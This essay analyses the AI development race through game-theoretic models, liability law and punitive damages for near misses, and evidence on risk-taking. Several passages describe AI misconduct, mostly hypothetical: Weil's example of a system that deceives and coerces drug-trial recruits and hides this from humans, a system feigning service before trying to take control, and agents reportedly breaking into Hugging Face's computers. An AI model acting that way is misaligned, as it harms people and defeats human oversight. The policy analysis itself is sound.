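*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, drops the assumption that the rival is certain to press ahead. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will build general AI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

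Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| Shared cost and the country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 10, hold back | 60 | 34 |
| Cost 10, accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| Cost 30, hold back | 60 | 14 |
| Cost 30, accelerate | 46 | 30 |

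If the rival accelerates, the country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 30. The country suffers the loss either way, so the loss doesn't affect its choice, which is Tan's cancellation. If the rival holds back, the country can avoid the loss by holding back too, so it accelerates when the loss is 10 and holds back when the loss is 30.

The threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here. Below it, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Above it, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable because neither country gains by changing course alone. A worse catastrophe can therefore make restraint possible but not certain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race between states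 to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this sort rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan replies that the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his own describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. Algebra can't show whether rivals behave this way. Competitors already racing can still slow down if each sees the others doing so.

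In the RAND game, liability that falls only on a country or company that accelerates can make mutual restraint stable or deter a company that expects its rival to accelerate. With a shared cost of 10, expected damages of just over 6 would make mutual restraint stable by removing the gain from accelerating while the rival holds back. With a shared cost of 30, mutual restraint is stable without any liability. But however bad the catastrophe would be, a company that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate unless it expects to pay at least 16 in damages. A moderate liability rule could therefore help only companies that are willing to trust each other.

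The cancellation is also incomplete if each racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates the whole risk, and they name this as a limitation. Suppose instead that the shared loss is 20 when one country accelerates and 40 when both do. If its rival accelerated, a country would then get 24 by holding back and 20 by accelerating, so it would hold back. This assumption may fit AI companies better, at least for accidents that any one company's system could cause by itself.

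Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance in each that general AI arrives. Both countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime, and each can punish a cheating rival by accelerating permanently. When general AI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, restraint can last if the countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. Restraint is harder to sustain when general AI seems close, because a country that cheats may win before the punishment matters. The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating.

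### Can a country gain by pausing alone?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium would serve each country's own interest if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to that.

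For evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable.
- If it costs more than about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In the last result, a state pauses even though its rival is racing, which seems to contradict Tan. It does so because pausing still lowers the risk a little. When both states race, the risk is 15%. When one pauses, the racing state wins about 82% of the time and the pausing state wins the rest with a perfectly safe AI, so the risk falls to 12.3%. Because pausing alone lowers the risk by less than three percentage points, a state does it only if the catastrophe would do extreme harm. If its rival has already paused, racing would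 raise the risk from zero to 12.3%, so the prospect of much less harm is enough to deter it.

A state that has stopped developing AI can hardly have an 18% chance of beating one that is racing. If its chance were zero, the racing state would always win, the risk would be 15% whether or not the other state paused, and the harm from a catastrophe would again cancel out of the comparison between racing and pausing. The argument for pausing alone, unlike the argument for pausing together, therefore depends on the generous assumption that a state can pause and still have a chance of winning.

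If one state is ahead, a catastrophe deters it more easily than its rival. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same strategy. It would pause, even against a racing rival, once the loss from a catastrophe exceeded about 1.4. The state behind would keep racing until the loss exceeded about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Among companies, the one behind may also have the fewest assets to lose in court, so liability could be weakest against the competitor that most needs deterring.

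Roussel and colleagues believe states see a loss of control over AI as increasingly harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. President Trump was still rejecting calls to slow down in September 2026.

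### Firms that can watch each other

Companies adjust their speed continually, and safety research continues while they wait. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models both, with two firms that respond to each other's pace. Safety advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety does.

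Suppose that full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth if its rival's speed stays the same, but only 10 if the rival speeds up too. If getting ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on how that risk compares with these two gains. Below 10% a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 20%, pacing is stable and racing all the time is not.

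A firm that is ahead can make everyone safer by slowing down, even if its rival never slows, because the risk depends on the most capable system. The benefit lasts until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead over such a rival races because it gets 0.345 by racing throughout and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up. At a higher risk, slowing down for a while is better. Tan's cancellation excludes this benefit because his follower can deploy an equally dangerous AI at once.

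The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society. Liability could make them do so for accidents that leave them able to pay.

In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger comes from developing more advanced AI, not from using existing AI. Either firm can stop developing for good and keep earning from the technology it has, and the risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, greater danger leads them to stop sooner. In one example, they advance by at most about 3.5 units of technology. Doubling the danger at every level reduces that limit to 1.7, and doubling it again reduces it to zero.

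These two models contradict Tan's conclusion that danger cannot restrain a race, but not his algebra, because they vary the probability of disaster and his result is about the size of the loss. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* stops because it knows its rival will see it stop and, with nobody left to race, will prefer to stop too. Its decision therefore removes the shared risk, which Tan's follower cannot do.

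At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads one leading laboratory, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his reply, "I think so", and report that Dario Amodei, who heads another, agreed that this would be better for the world. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, but they are what one would expect from people in a coordination game.

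In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, the result can be that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be one that never stops, which is close to what Tan assumes about everyone. If firms trust each other more, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and with a great deal of trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely.

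Better monitoring doesn't always help. A firm that can quickly detect when its rival stops has less to lose by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, this temptation to wait can keep both firms from stopping immediately when they otherwise would have. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is even faster.

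## Can a judgment be enforced after a catastrophe or against a dominant winner?

Liability restrains a racing company only if its leaders expect to pay. They might have several reasons to expect not to pay, some much better supported than others.

| Why nobody collects | What the claim rests on | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives to sue, or the courts have stopped working | The scale of the catastrophe | None |
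| The damages exceed everything the company owns | Bankruptcy law and limited liability | Nuclear accidents, for which Congress capped liability in 1957 |
| The winner is too powerful to compel | Speculation about future power | None |
| A government protects the company | Existing law and political motives | Gun makers, which Congress shielded in 2005 |
| The judgment comes after the race is over | Ordinary delays in court | Large tort cases generally |

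No legal reform can make a company pay after human extinction, or after a disaster that leaves no working courts. Anthropic nevertheless told California lawmakers, in a letter about a proposed AI safety law, that it preferred "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" to enforcing rules before any harm. Weil objects in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this approach cannot deter a company from risking extinction, a danger that Anthropic's own chief executive had publicly called a global priority.

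### The nuclear precedent

Legislators have dealt before with damages that could exceed what a company owns. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the operators of American nuclear plants could owe after an accident and made them buy insurance up to that limit. The public in effect bears the risk of larger losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that international agreements on nuclear accidents direct claims to the reactor's operator, who is liable without proof of fault. Victims therefore know whom to sue.

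Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI developers. He argues that a cap need not make a company less careful, because its assets already limit what it can pay. A cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than now. He also thinks raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably not make companies more careful and would only make them do less of the risky activity.

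That last effect may be what a policy against racing needs, because a company that releases fewer models, or releases them later, is racing less even if it takes no more care over each one. Whether a higher cap would also lead to more care depends on how well precautions work. In the earlier worked example, companies with more to lose were more careful, but that result came from an assumed link between spending and safety.

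Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can prevent accidents that the operator would never fully pay for, but nobody can yet do the same for advanced AI.

The American scheme also shows how a government can take on a risk without encouraging anyone to reduce it. Operators paid the government a fee for covering part of their liability. According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), the government set the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee.

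### Powerful winners and protective governments

To enforce a court judgment against a company, banks have to hand over its funds and officials have to seize its property. The company could safely ignore the judgment only if it controlled these institutions or could frighten them into refusing. AI companies in 2026 are far from having such power, since governments can still exert authority over their suppliers. The prediction that a winner will be beyond the law is about systems that don't exist yet, but leaders who believe it will discount the threat of damages today.

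A company can escape liability without defying the government if the government wants to protect it. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun makers from liability for crimes that people commit with their products, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Federal proposals in 2025 called for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) saw the moratorium as a threat to emerging ways of holding companies accountable.

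A safety law can protect companies from lawsuits, because judges sometimes conclude that it has displaced the right to sue. Weil said in the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that legislators can prevent this with a clause that expressly preserves that right.

If a government nationalises its leading AI companies, sovereign immunity generally protects it from lawsuits unless it agrees to be sued. Weil doubts that a government worried about an arms race would agree. If it did, the public would pay the damages, and officials would still respond mainly to political pressure.

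Foreign courts may not help much either. They can order a developer to pay, but collecting the money is difficult if the developer has few assets in their country. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he admits this may not be feasible.

Delay can weaken the deterrent effect of a judgment even if the winner gains no political power. If a case takes six years and the race ends after two, the company pays either as a winner, for whom the sum may be small, or as a loser with little left. Passing liability rules in advance, as Weil proposes, lets companies know earlier what they might owe, but it doesn't make them pay sooner.

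### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He would therefore collect the money before a catastrophe, by charging a company for the risk of one when its conduct causes a near miss.

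Weil's main example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans involved. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. It adds that sum in punitive damages, or $20 million per participant. Weil has also considered paying part of such awards into a fund for AI safety.

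Paying $2 billion makes the company bear the full risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. Suppose instead that a company's conduct has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an $80 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $8 billion. Since the company will pay only one time in a hundred, the award has to be $800 billion. In general,

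near-miss award = chance of catastrophe × damage from catastrophe ÷ chance of a near miss

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's own formula. It multiplies the expected cost of the catastrophe, $8 billion here, by the ratio of the plaintiff's injury to all the compensable harm the company could expect to cause. The result in this example is $800 billion, because the near miss did 100 times as much harm as the company could expect.

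But Weil also suggests that courts could base the award on the harm the system has actually done. The award would then be $8 billion, and the company would expect to pay $80 million for a risk whose expected harm to everyone else is a hundred times as large. This shortcut works only if near misses are almost certain.

### An award larger than the company

An $800 billion award, like any other judgment, is limited by what claimants can collect. If they can collect only $100 billion, the company expects to pay $1 billion for a risk valued at $8 billion. This is still a large improvement on ordinary damages, which the company would pay only after a catastrophe. Its expected payment would then be $10 million, assuming the courts were still working.

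The largest catastrophe that near-miss awards can fully cover equals the company's collectible assets multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. Weil uses the same rule. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages can deal with harms 1,000 times as large as the most that insurance can cover. If there are only 10, punitive damages are unlikely to make companies reduce the most extreme risks.

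| Near misses for each catastrophe | Largest catastrophe covered if claimants can collect $20 billion | If they can collect $100 billion | If they can collect $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.2 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 100 | $2 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 1,000 | $20 trillion | $100 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. A company with $1 trillion could cover the expected cost of extinction through damages for near misses only if near misses were at least 80,000 times as likely as extinction.

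The limit also weakens the part of Weil's formula meant to discourage companies from eliminating small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula raises the award as near misses become rarer. If the company in the example halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, the award doubles to $1,600 billion, so the company's expected punitive damages stay at $8 billion.

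The formula also sets higher awards for accidents closely tied to the larger danger. Suppose precautions that halve one kind of accident also halve the chance of catastrophe, while precautions that halve another kind reduce that chance by only 10%. If the injuries are equally costly, the first kind leads to five times the punitive damages.

These incentives fail when a company cannot pay the award. If the company can lose only $100 billion, halving the chance of a near miss cuts its expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million. Halving the chance of catastrophe instead would reduce the award from $800 billion to $400 billion, but the company would pay $100 billion either way. It would therefore have a reason to prevent near misses but no additional reason to prevent a catastrophe, unless the same precautions did both.

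This is why compulsory insurance matters to Weil's scheme, which would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. But he told Filan that existing policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, even less than Trout's estimate of $20 billion. For the largest risks, an insurance requirement would therefore be mostly a ban, because a company without enough cover or capital could not deploy its model.

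### Will a near miss come first?

Filan suggested to Weil that a very capable AI system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with no near miss in between. Weil replied that a dangerous system could cause a smaller accident first in several ways. It might pursue only its current task and not care whether it is discovered afterwards, or it might try to take control and fail. Even if one model gave no warning, a slightly different one might have, and the developer could not be sure in advance which kind it had built.

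Weil adds that companies only need to expect near misses for the threat of damages to deter them. If it does, they will take enough care to avoid most near misses and may never pay. He thinks one likely near miss for each dangerous system could be enough in principle, but he agreed with Filan that several would be better because juries vary. AI agents have already broken into Hugging Face's computers, which might count as a near miss, but a handful of such accidents cannot show how many to expect for each catastrophe.

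Weil points out that a system with a better understanding of its situation might pretend to serve its users until it had a chance to do something more ambitious. Near misses could therefore become rarer as systems become more capable and the possible catastrophe gets worse. If such warnings turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

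### Can a jury put a number on the risk?

Trout doubts that courts could estimate how closely an accident is connected to a much larger danger. He expects their estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, which would leave developers unsure what to fix. A company might then decide that a strong legal team is a safer investment than better precautions.

Expert witnesses could disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. In the $80 trillion example, an estimate of one in a million would support an award of $8 billion, while an estimate of one in a thousand would support $8 trillion.

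Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even if nobody states it. A regulator must estimate the risk before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury can study how a particular system failed. The jury would ask what risk a reasonable developer should have seen when deploying the system. Researchers could help by testing whether the system was capable of causing a given disaster and how likely it was to do so.

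The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler method, a fixed formula that would increase punitive damages with the number of warning signs present in an accident. This would limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary and that courts would still need discretion because many of the signs are matters of degree.

Weil also argues that random errors in jury awards do little damage as long as juries are not biased, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. This is true only if they can pay the awards. Suppose that the correct award is $80 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $140 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $100 billion would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, which averages only $60 billion.

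After a fatal accident in the United States, certain relatives can sue for their own losses, and the victim's estate can sue for losses the victim suffered before dying. In almost every state, nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who lost it. Taken literally, these rules would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. Weil thinks courts that accepted the rest of his argument would not go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule because it undervalues deaths in general.

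### Would American courts allow the award?

In Weil's drug-trial example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits that ratio, and Trout warns that Weil's unprecedented use of punitive damages might violate that guarantee. He adds that such a change would affect all of tort law. Weil replies that state courts have the power to make the change and that some precedents support high multiples. He thinks a statute might resolve much of the constitutional concern, since it would warn companies in advance.

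Weil does not expect courts to act on their own. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should reflect a wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability, but courts have not adopted this rule. Legislatures may be no easier to persuade, because statutes that change tort law almost always make it harder to sue. Weil told Filan that his plan might look moderate if politicians began to consider banning or pausing advanced AI. He was still promoting it in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026) that combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. To pass the plan during an international race, a government would have to impose heavy costs on companies it might prefer to protect.

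### A company that expects to control the future

A reader who commented on Weil's online summary of his proposal worried that tort law deters an accident only if the company responsible will not gain control of the future before the courts finish the case. Better estimates and larger awards cannot solve this problem. The case would be huge and complicated, and the courts would have to hear it while the government and the economy were still dealing with the damage.

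Weil agreed in his reply that his scheme would work badly if companies expected few near misses, which is one version of this concern. He was not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks. But the reader's point about control applies even if near misses are common. A court could set the right award after a near miss, and the company would still disregard it if it expected to be beyond the court's reach before it had to pay.

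In the earlier example of a race for a $1,000 billion prize, break-even liability was $5,000 billion for a company that always had to pay.

Now suppose a winner never pays, and harm is equally likely whether the company wins or loses. If the company goes fast, it has a 50% chance of losing and a 5% chance of causing harm, so it pays in 2.5% of cases. If it goes carefully, those chances are 70% and 1%, so it pays in 0.7% of cases. Speed adds only 1.8 percentage points to its chance of paying, instead of 4, so break-even liability rises to about $11,100 billion.

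Liability can even encourage the company to race, because winning would be a way to avoid paying. If speed raised the chance of harm only from 5% to 6%, the company would pay in 3% of cases after going fast and 3.5% after going carefully. With a judgment of $1,000 billion, going fast would cut its expected payment by $5 billion. If only the winner's system were powerful enough to do serious harm, nobody would ever pay, so no judgment could deter anyone.

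Leaders who think winning might put them beyond the law are much easier to deter than those who are nearly certain it would. If the company in the original example believes a winner has a 10% chance of escaping payment, break-even liability is about $5,300 billion, only slightly more than before. The reader's objection is therefore most serious for leaders who are nearly certain. Insurance premiums and other payments due before deployment could still affect these leaders, because courts can enforce the law against the company at that stage.

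### Reasons for care that do not depend on a final judgment

A leader who could die in a catastrophe has a personal reason to prevent it. Weil accepts this but thinks the incentive is far too small. He gave Filan the example of a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. If each life is worth $10 million, the risk costs humanity $80 billion on average, which is more than the $50 billion the company can expect to make. A leader who puts the same value on their own life bears $10 of that cost.

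Filan pointed out that many people think the danger from AI development as a whole is above 10%. A leader who believed this about their own system would have a much stronger reason to be careful. But a rival might take the same risk anyway, so fear of death is a better reason for precautions that preserve the company's lead than for ones that sacrifice it.

Lawsuits over ordinary harms can put pressure on companies long before any race ends. In August 2025 the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. No court had tested these claims when the estate filed them, but the estate was able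 to sue OpenAI for racing within 15 months of the launch.

Such a case can hurt a company even if it never reaches a verdict. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of research which found that reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Plaintiffs who have to prove negligence also have an incentive to search for evidence of hurried decisions and make it public. Strict liability, which Weil prefers, would weaken that incentive but not remove it, because evidence of serious wrongdoing tends to increase the award.

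Compensation for ordinary injuries is tiny compared with a prize worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The precautions that stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide may also do little to prevent a larger disaster. Lawsuits over such injuries are most likely to slow a company that still needs the trust of customers and investors to stay in the race.

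## Do people and firms take more risk when losses are capped or a rival is close?

The theory of capped losses predicts that companies take less care when they have less to lose. Researchers can test this in polluting industries, where courts and regulators have sometimes changed how much a company could lose without changing the rest of its business. In 1998 the US Supreme Court reduced what many parent companies could lose if a subsidiary polluted. In 2001 Texas did the reverse for its oil and gas drillers by requiring them to insure against damage they could not pay for.

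### A ruling that protected parent companies

The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of about $43 million for each site on the government's priority list. A subsidiary may be unable to pay, and American appeals courts used to disagree about when its parent company had to pay instead. Courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader rules in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Ordinary oversight of a subsidiary no longer made a parent liable anywhere, although a parent that ran the polluting facility itself could still have to pay.

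Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. The ruling gave parents protection in the first group of regions but changed little in the second, so plants in the second group served as the comparison. The data cover toxic releases from 1994 to 2003 by plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that released the same chemicals, so that trouble at one company or a shift in the use of one chemical would not distort the result.

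After the ruling, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic releases into the ground by about 5% to 9% relative to the comparison plants. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Independent plants, which had no parent for the ruling to protect, showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is unlikely to explain the result.

Output and employment at the plants barely changed, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. However, the plants made 15% to 17% fewer waste-reducing changes to equipment and production processes. The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, whose debts a parent was most likely to face. It also came from companies whose executives gained more when the share price became more volatile, as expected from the earlier argument about share options.

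The exact percentages may be unreliable. Nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution, and because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, warn that this common method produces estimates that have no natural meaning and can have the wrong sign. They re-estimated one result from each of six finance papers on patents or toxic releases, using a method better suited to such data, and the effect changed sign in three.

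Two of Akey and Appel's findings do not depend on the logarithm: process changes fell, and plants with publicly traded parents became about three percentage points more likely to release a given chemical into the ground at all. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

Even if the study's estimate is right, the effect is much smaller than in the earlier worked example, where reducing a company's possible loss from $1,000 billion to $100 billion made an accident ten times as likely. The ruling was a milder change, because a subsidiary still had its own assets at stake and other environmental rules still applied to working plants. Ground pollution is also a routine by-product that a company can measure every year, and companies may respond differently to a disaster that has never happened. The study therefore supports the theory that capping losses makes companies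 less careful, but it doesn't show how strongly a cap would affect the care an AI company takes.

### Making Texas drillers carry insurance

The 2001 Texas rule was meant to stop drillers from using bankruptcy to avoid paying for pollution. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, so a poor company with a bad record could expect to pay the most.

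Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large companies responded to the rule. Large companies could already pay for more of the damage they might do, so the rule gave them less reason to change. According to Boomhower's online appendix, the state regulator set each company's licence renewal month, and companies could not manipulate it.

Small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the change, while large drillers' compliance did not change meaningfully. Better practices explain only part of the improvement. Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records. The rest was mainly high-cost production that may have done more harm than good.

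The comparison is imperfect because the large companies took over some of the small ones' business, so the rule affected them too. Still, companies in Texas became more careful when they had more to lose, just as companies in the Supreme Court case became less careful when they had less to lose.

Part of the improvement in Texas came from driving out companies that could not afford insurance. A similar rule might do less to slow an AI race, because some of the companies closest to general AI are also among the richest. It would have to work mainly by changing how those companies behave, and the Texas rule did not change how the large drillers behaved.

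### Passing the danger to a company that cannot pay

A company can also avoid liability by transferring the risk to a company with fewer assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American oil and gas wells change hands frequently, particularly low-revenue wells, which are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. Transferred wells produce similar amounts in later years, but their owners are less likely to plug them, which leaves an environmental risk.

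Corporate structure may serve the same purpose. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research in which one extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers. An AI company could similarly try releasing a risky model through a thinly funded subsidiary. If courts respected the separation, this would leave victims fewer assets to collect without making the model any safer.

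### Risk-taking in contests

None of these studies involves a race for a prize, so they cannot show what happens when a company also fears losing to a rival. Experiments on contests come closer, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews several decades of them. People often took more risk when it could improve their rank, when they were otherwise unlikely to win, and when more of the reward went to the winner. The effect varied with the contest's rules, the participants' standing and whether they had won or lost before.

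A player who is losing has a reason to gamble. Suppose the player is 10 points behind with one move left, and the leader's score is final. A safe move gains 5 points for certain, while a risky one has a 30% chance of gaining 15 and otherwise gains nothing. The risky move gains only 4.5 points on average, but it is the only one that can win. A company that expects the losers of a race to get nothing may see its choices the same way.

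### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han added a danger that grows each time a player cuts corners. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round, whatever the rival did: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

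The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two players split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. A player who finished behind faced no risk of a setback and kept the points from each round.

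Different groups played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference. From the second round onward, participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the maximum was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. A separate test of how much risk people would accept in simple gambles did not predict their choices in the race either.

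### Why a higher penalty may have made no difference

The rules of the game offer one explanation. The table, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's payoff formulas, shows a player's expected points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
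| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by developing unsafely, whether the rival is safe or unsafe. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival, playing safe against a safe one and unsafe against an unsafe one. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% makes unsafe development much less rewarding, but it doesn't change the better choice against either kind of rival. A much harsher penalty can therefore still give a player who expects an unsafe rival no reason to develop safely.

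For a player who can switch between safe and unsafe play, the best reply at 90% risk to a rival who always plays unsafe is to play safe once and unsafe from then on. This leaves the player half a step behind, with no prize and no risk, and earns 16.6 points on average instead of 6.8. At 60%, trying to tie for first place is still better. A player who calculated perfectly would therefore choose to lose at the higher risk, but that strategy isn't obvious to someone who has just joined a race.

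The lack of a difference also doesn't prove that penalties have no effect. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the true share of unsafe choices could be about five percentage points lower at 90% than at 60%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the two people in a pair influenced each other.

Participants did play unsafe more often at the lowest risk, 64% of the time. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, which suggests that people respond to a large enough change in the penalty. But Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex, risk preferences and the link between partners' choices.

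In their theoretical model of the game, people adopt strategies that earn more, and which strategy wins out depends strongly on the maximum risk. If people adopt the more successful strategies reliably, always playing unsafe wins out when the maximum risk is below about 20%. Between 20% and 60%, the winning strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Above 60%, it is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move, and unsafe play almost disappears.

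Real participants still played unsafe more than half the time at 90%. To fit this behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that people copy success only weakly and sometimes change strategy at random. The model can reproduce the averages only by treating much of the behaviour as noise.

### Did rivals make people less careful?

Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the kind of effect they had predicted, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the clearest pattern, people who had just chosen safe development had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development next if their rival had just chosen it. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development otherwise, that would raise the chance to about 65%.

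Some pairs may have been more reckless from the start, so this doesn't establish that one player's recklessness caused the other's. In a different analysis that allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the rival's move raised the odds by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title refers to it. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first move. In their simpler analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

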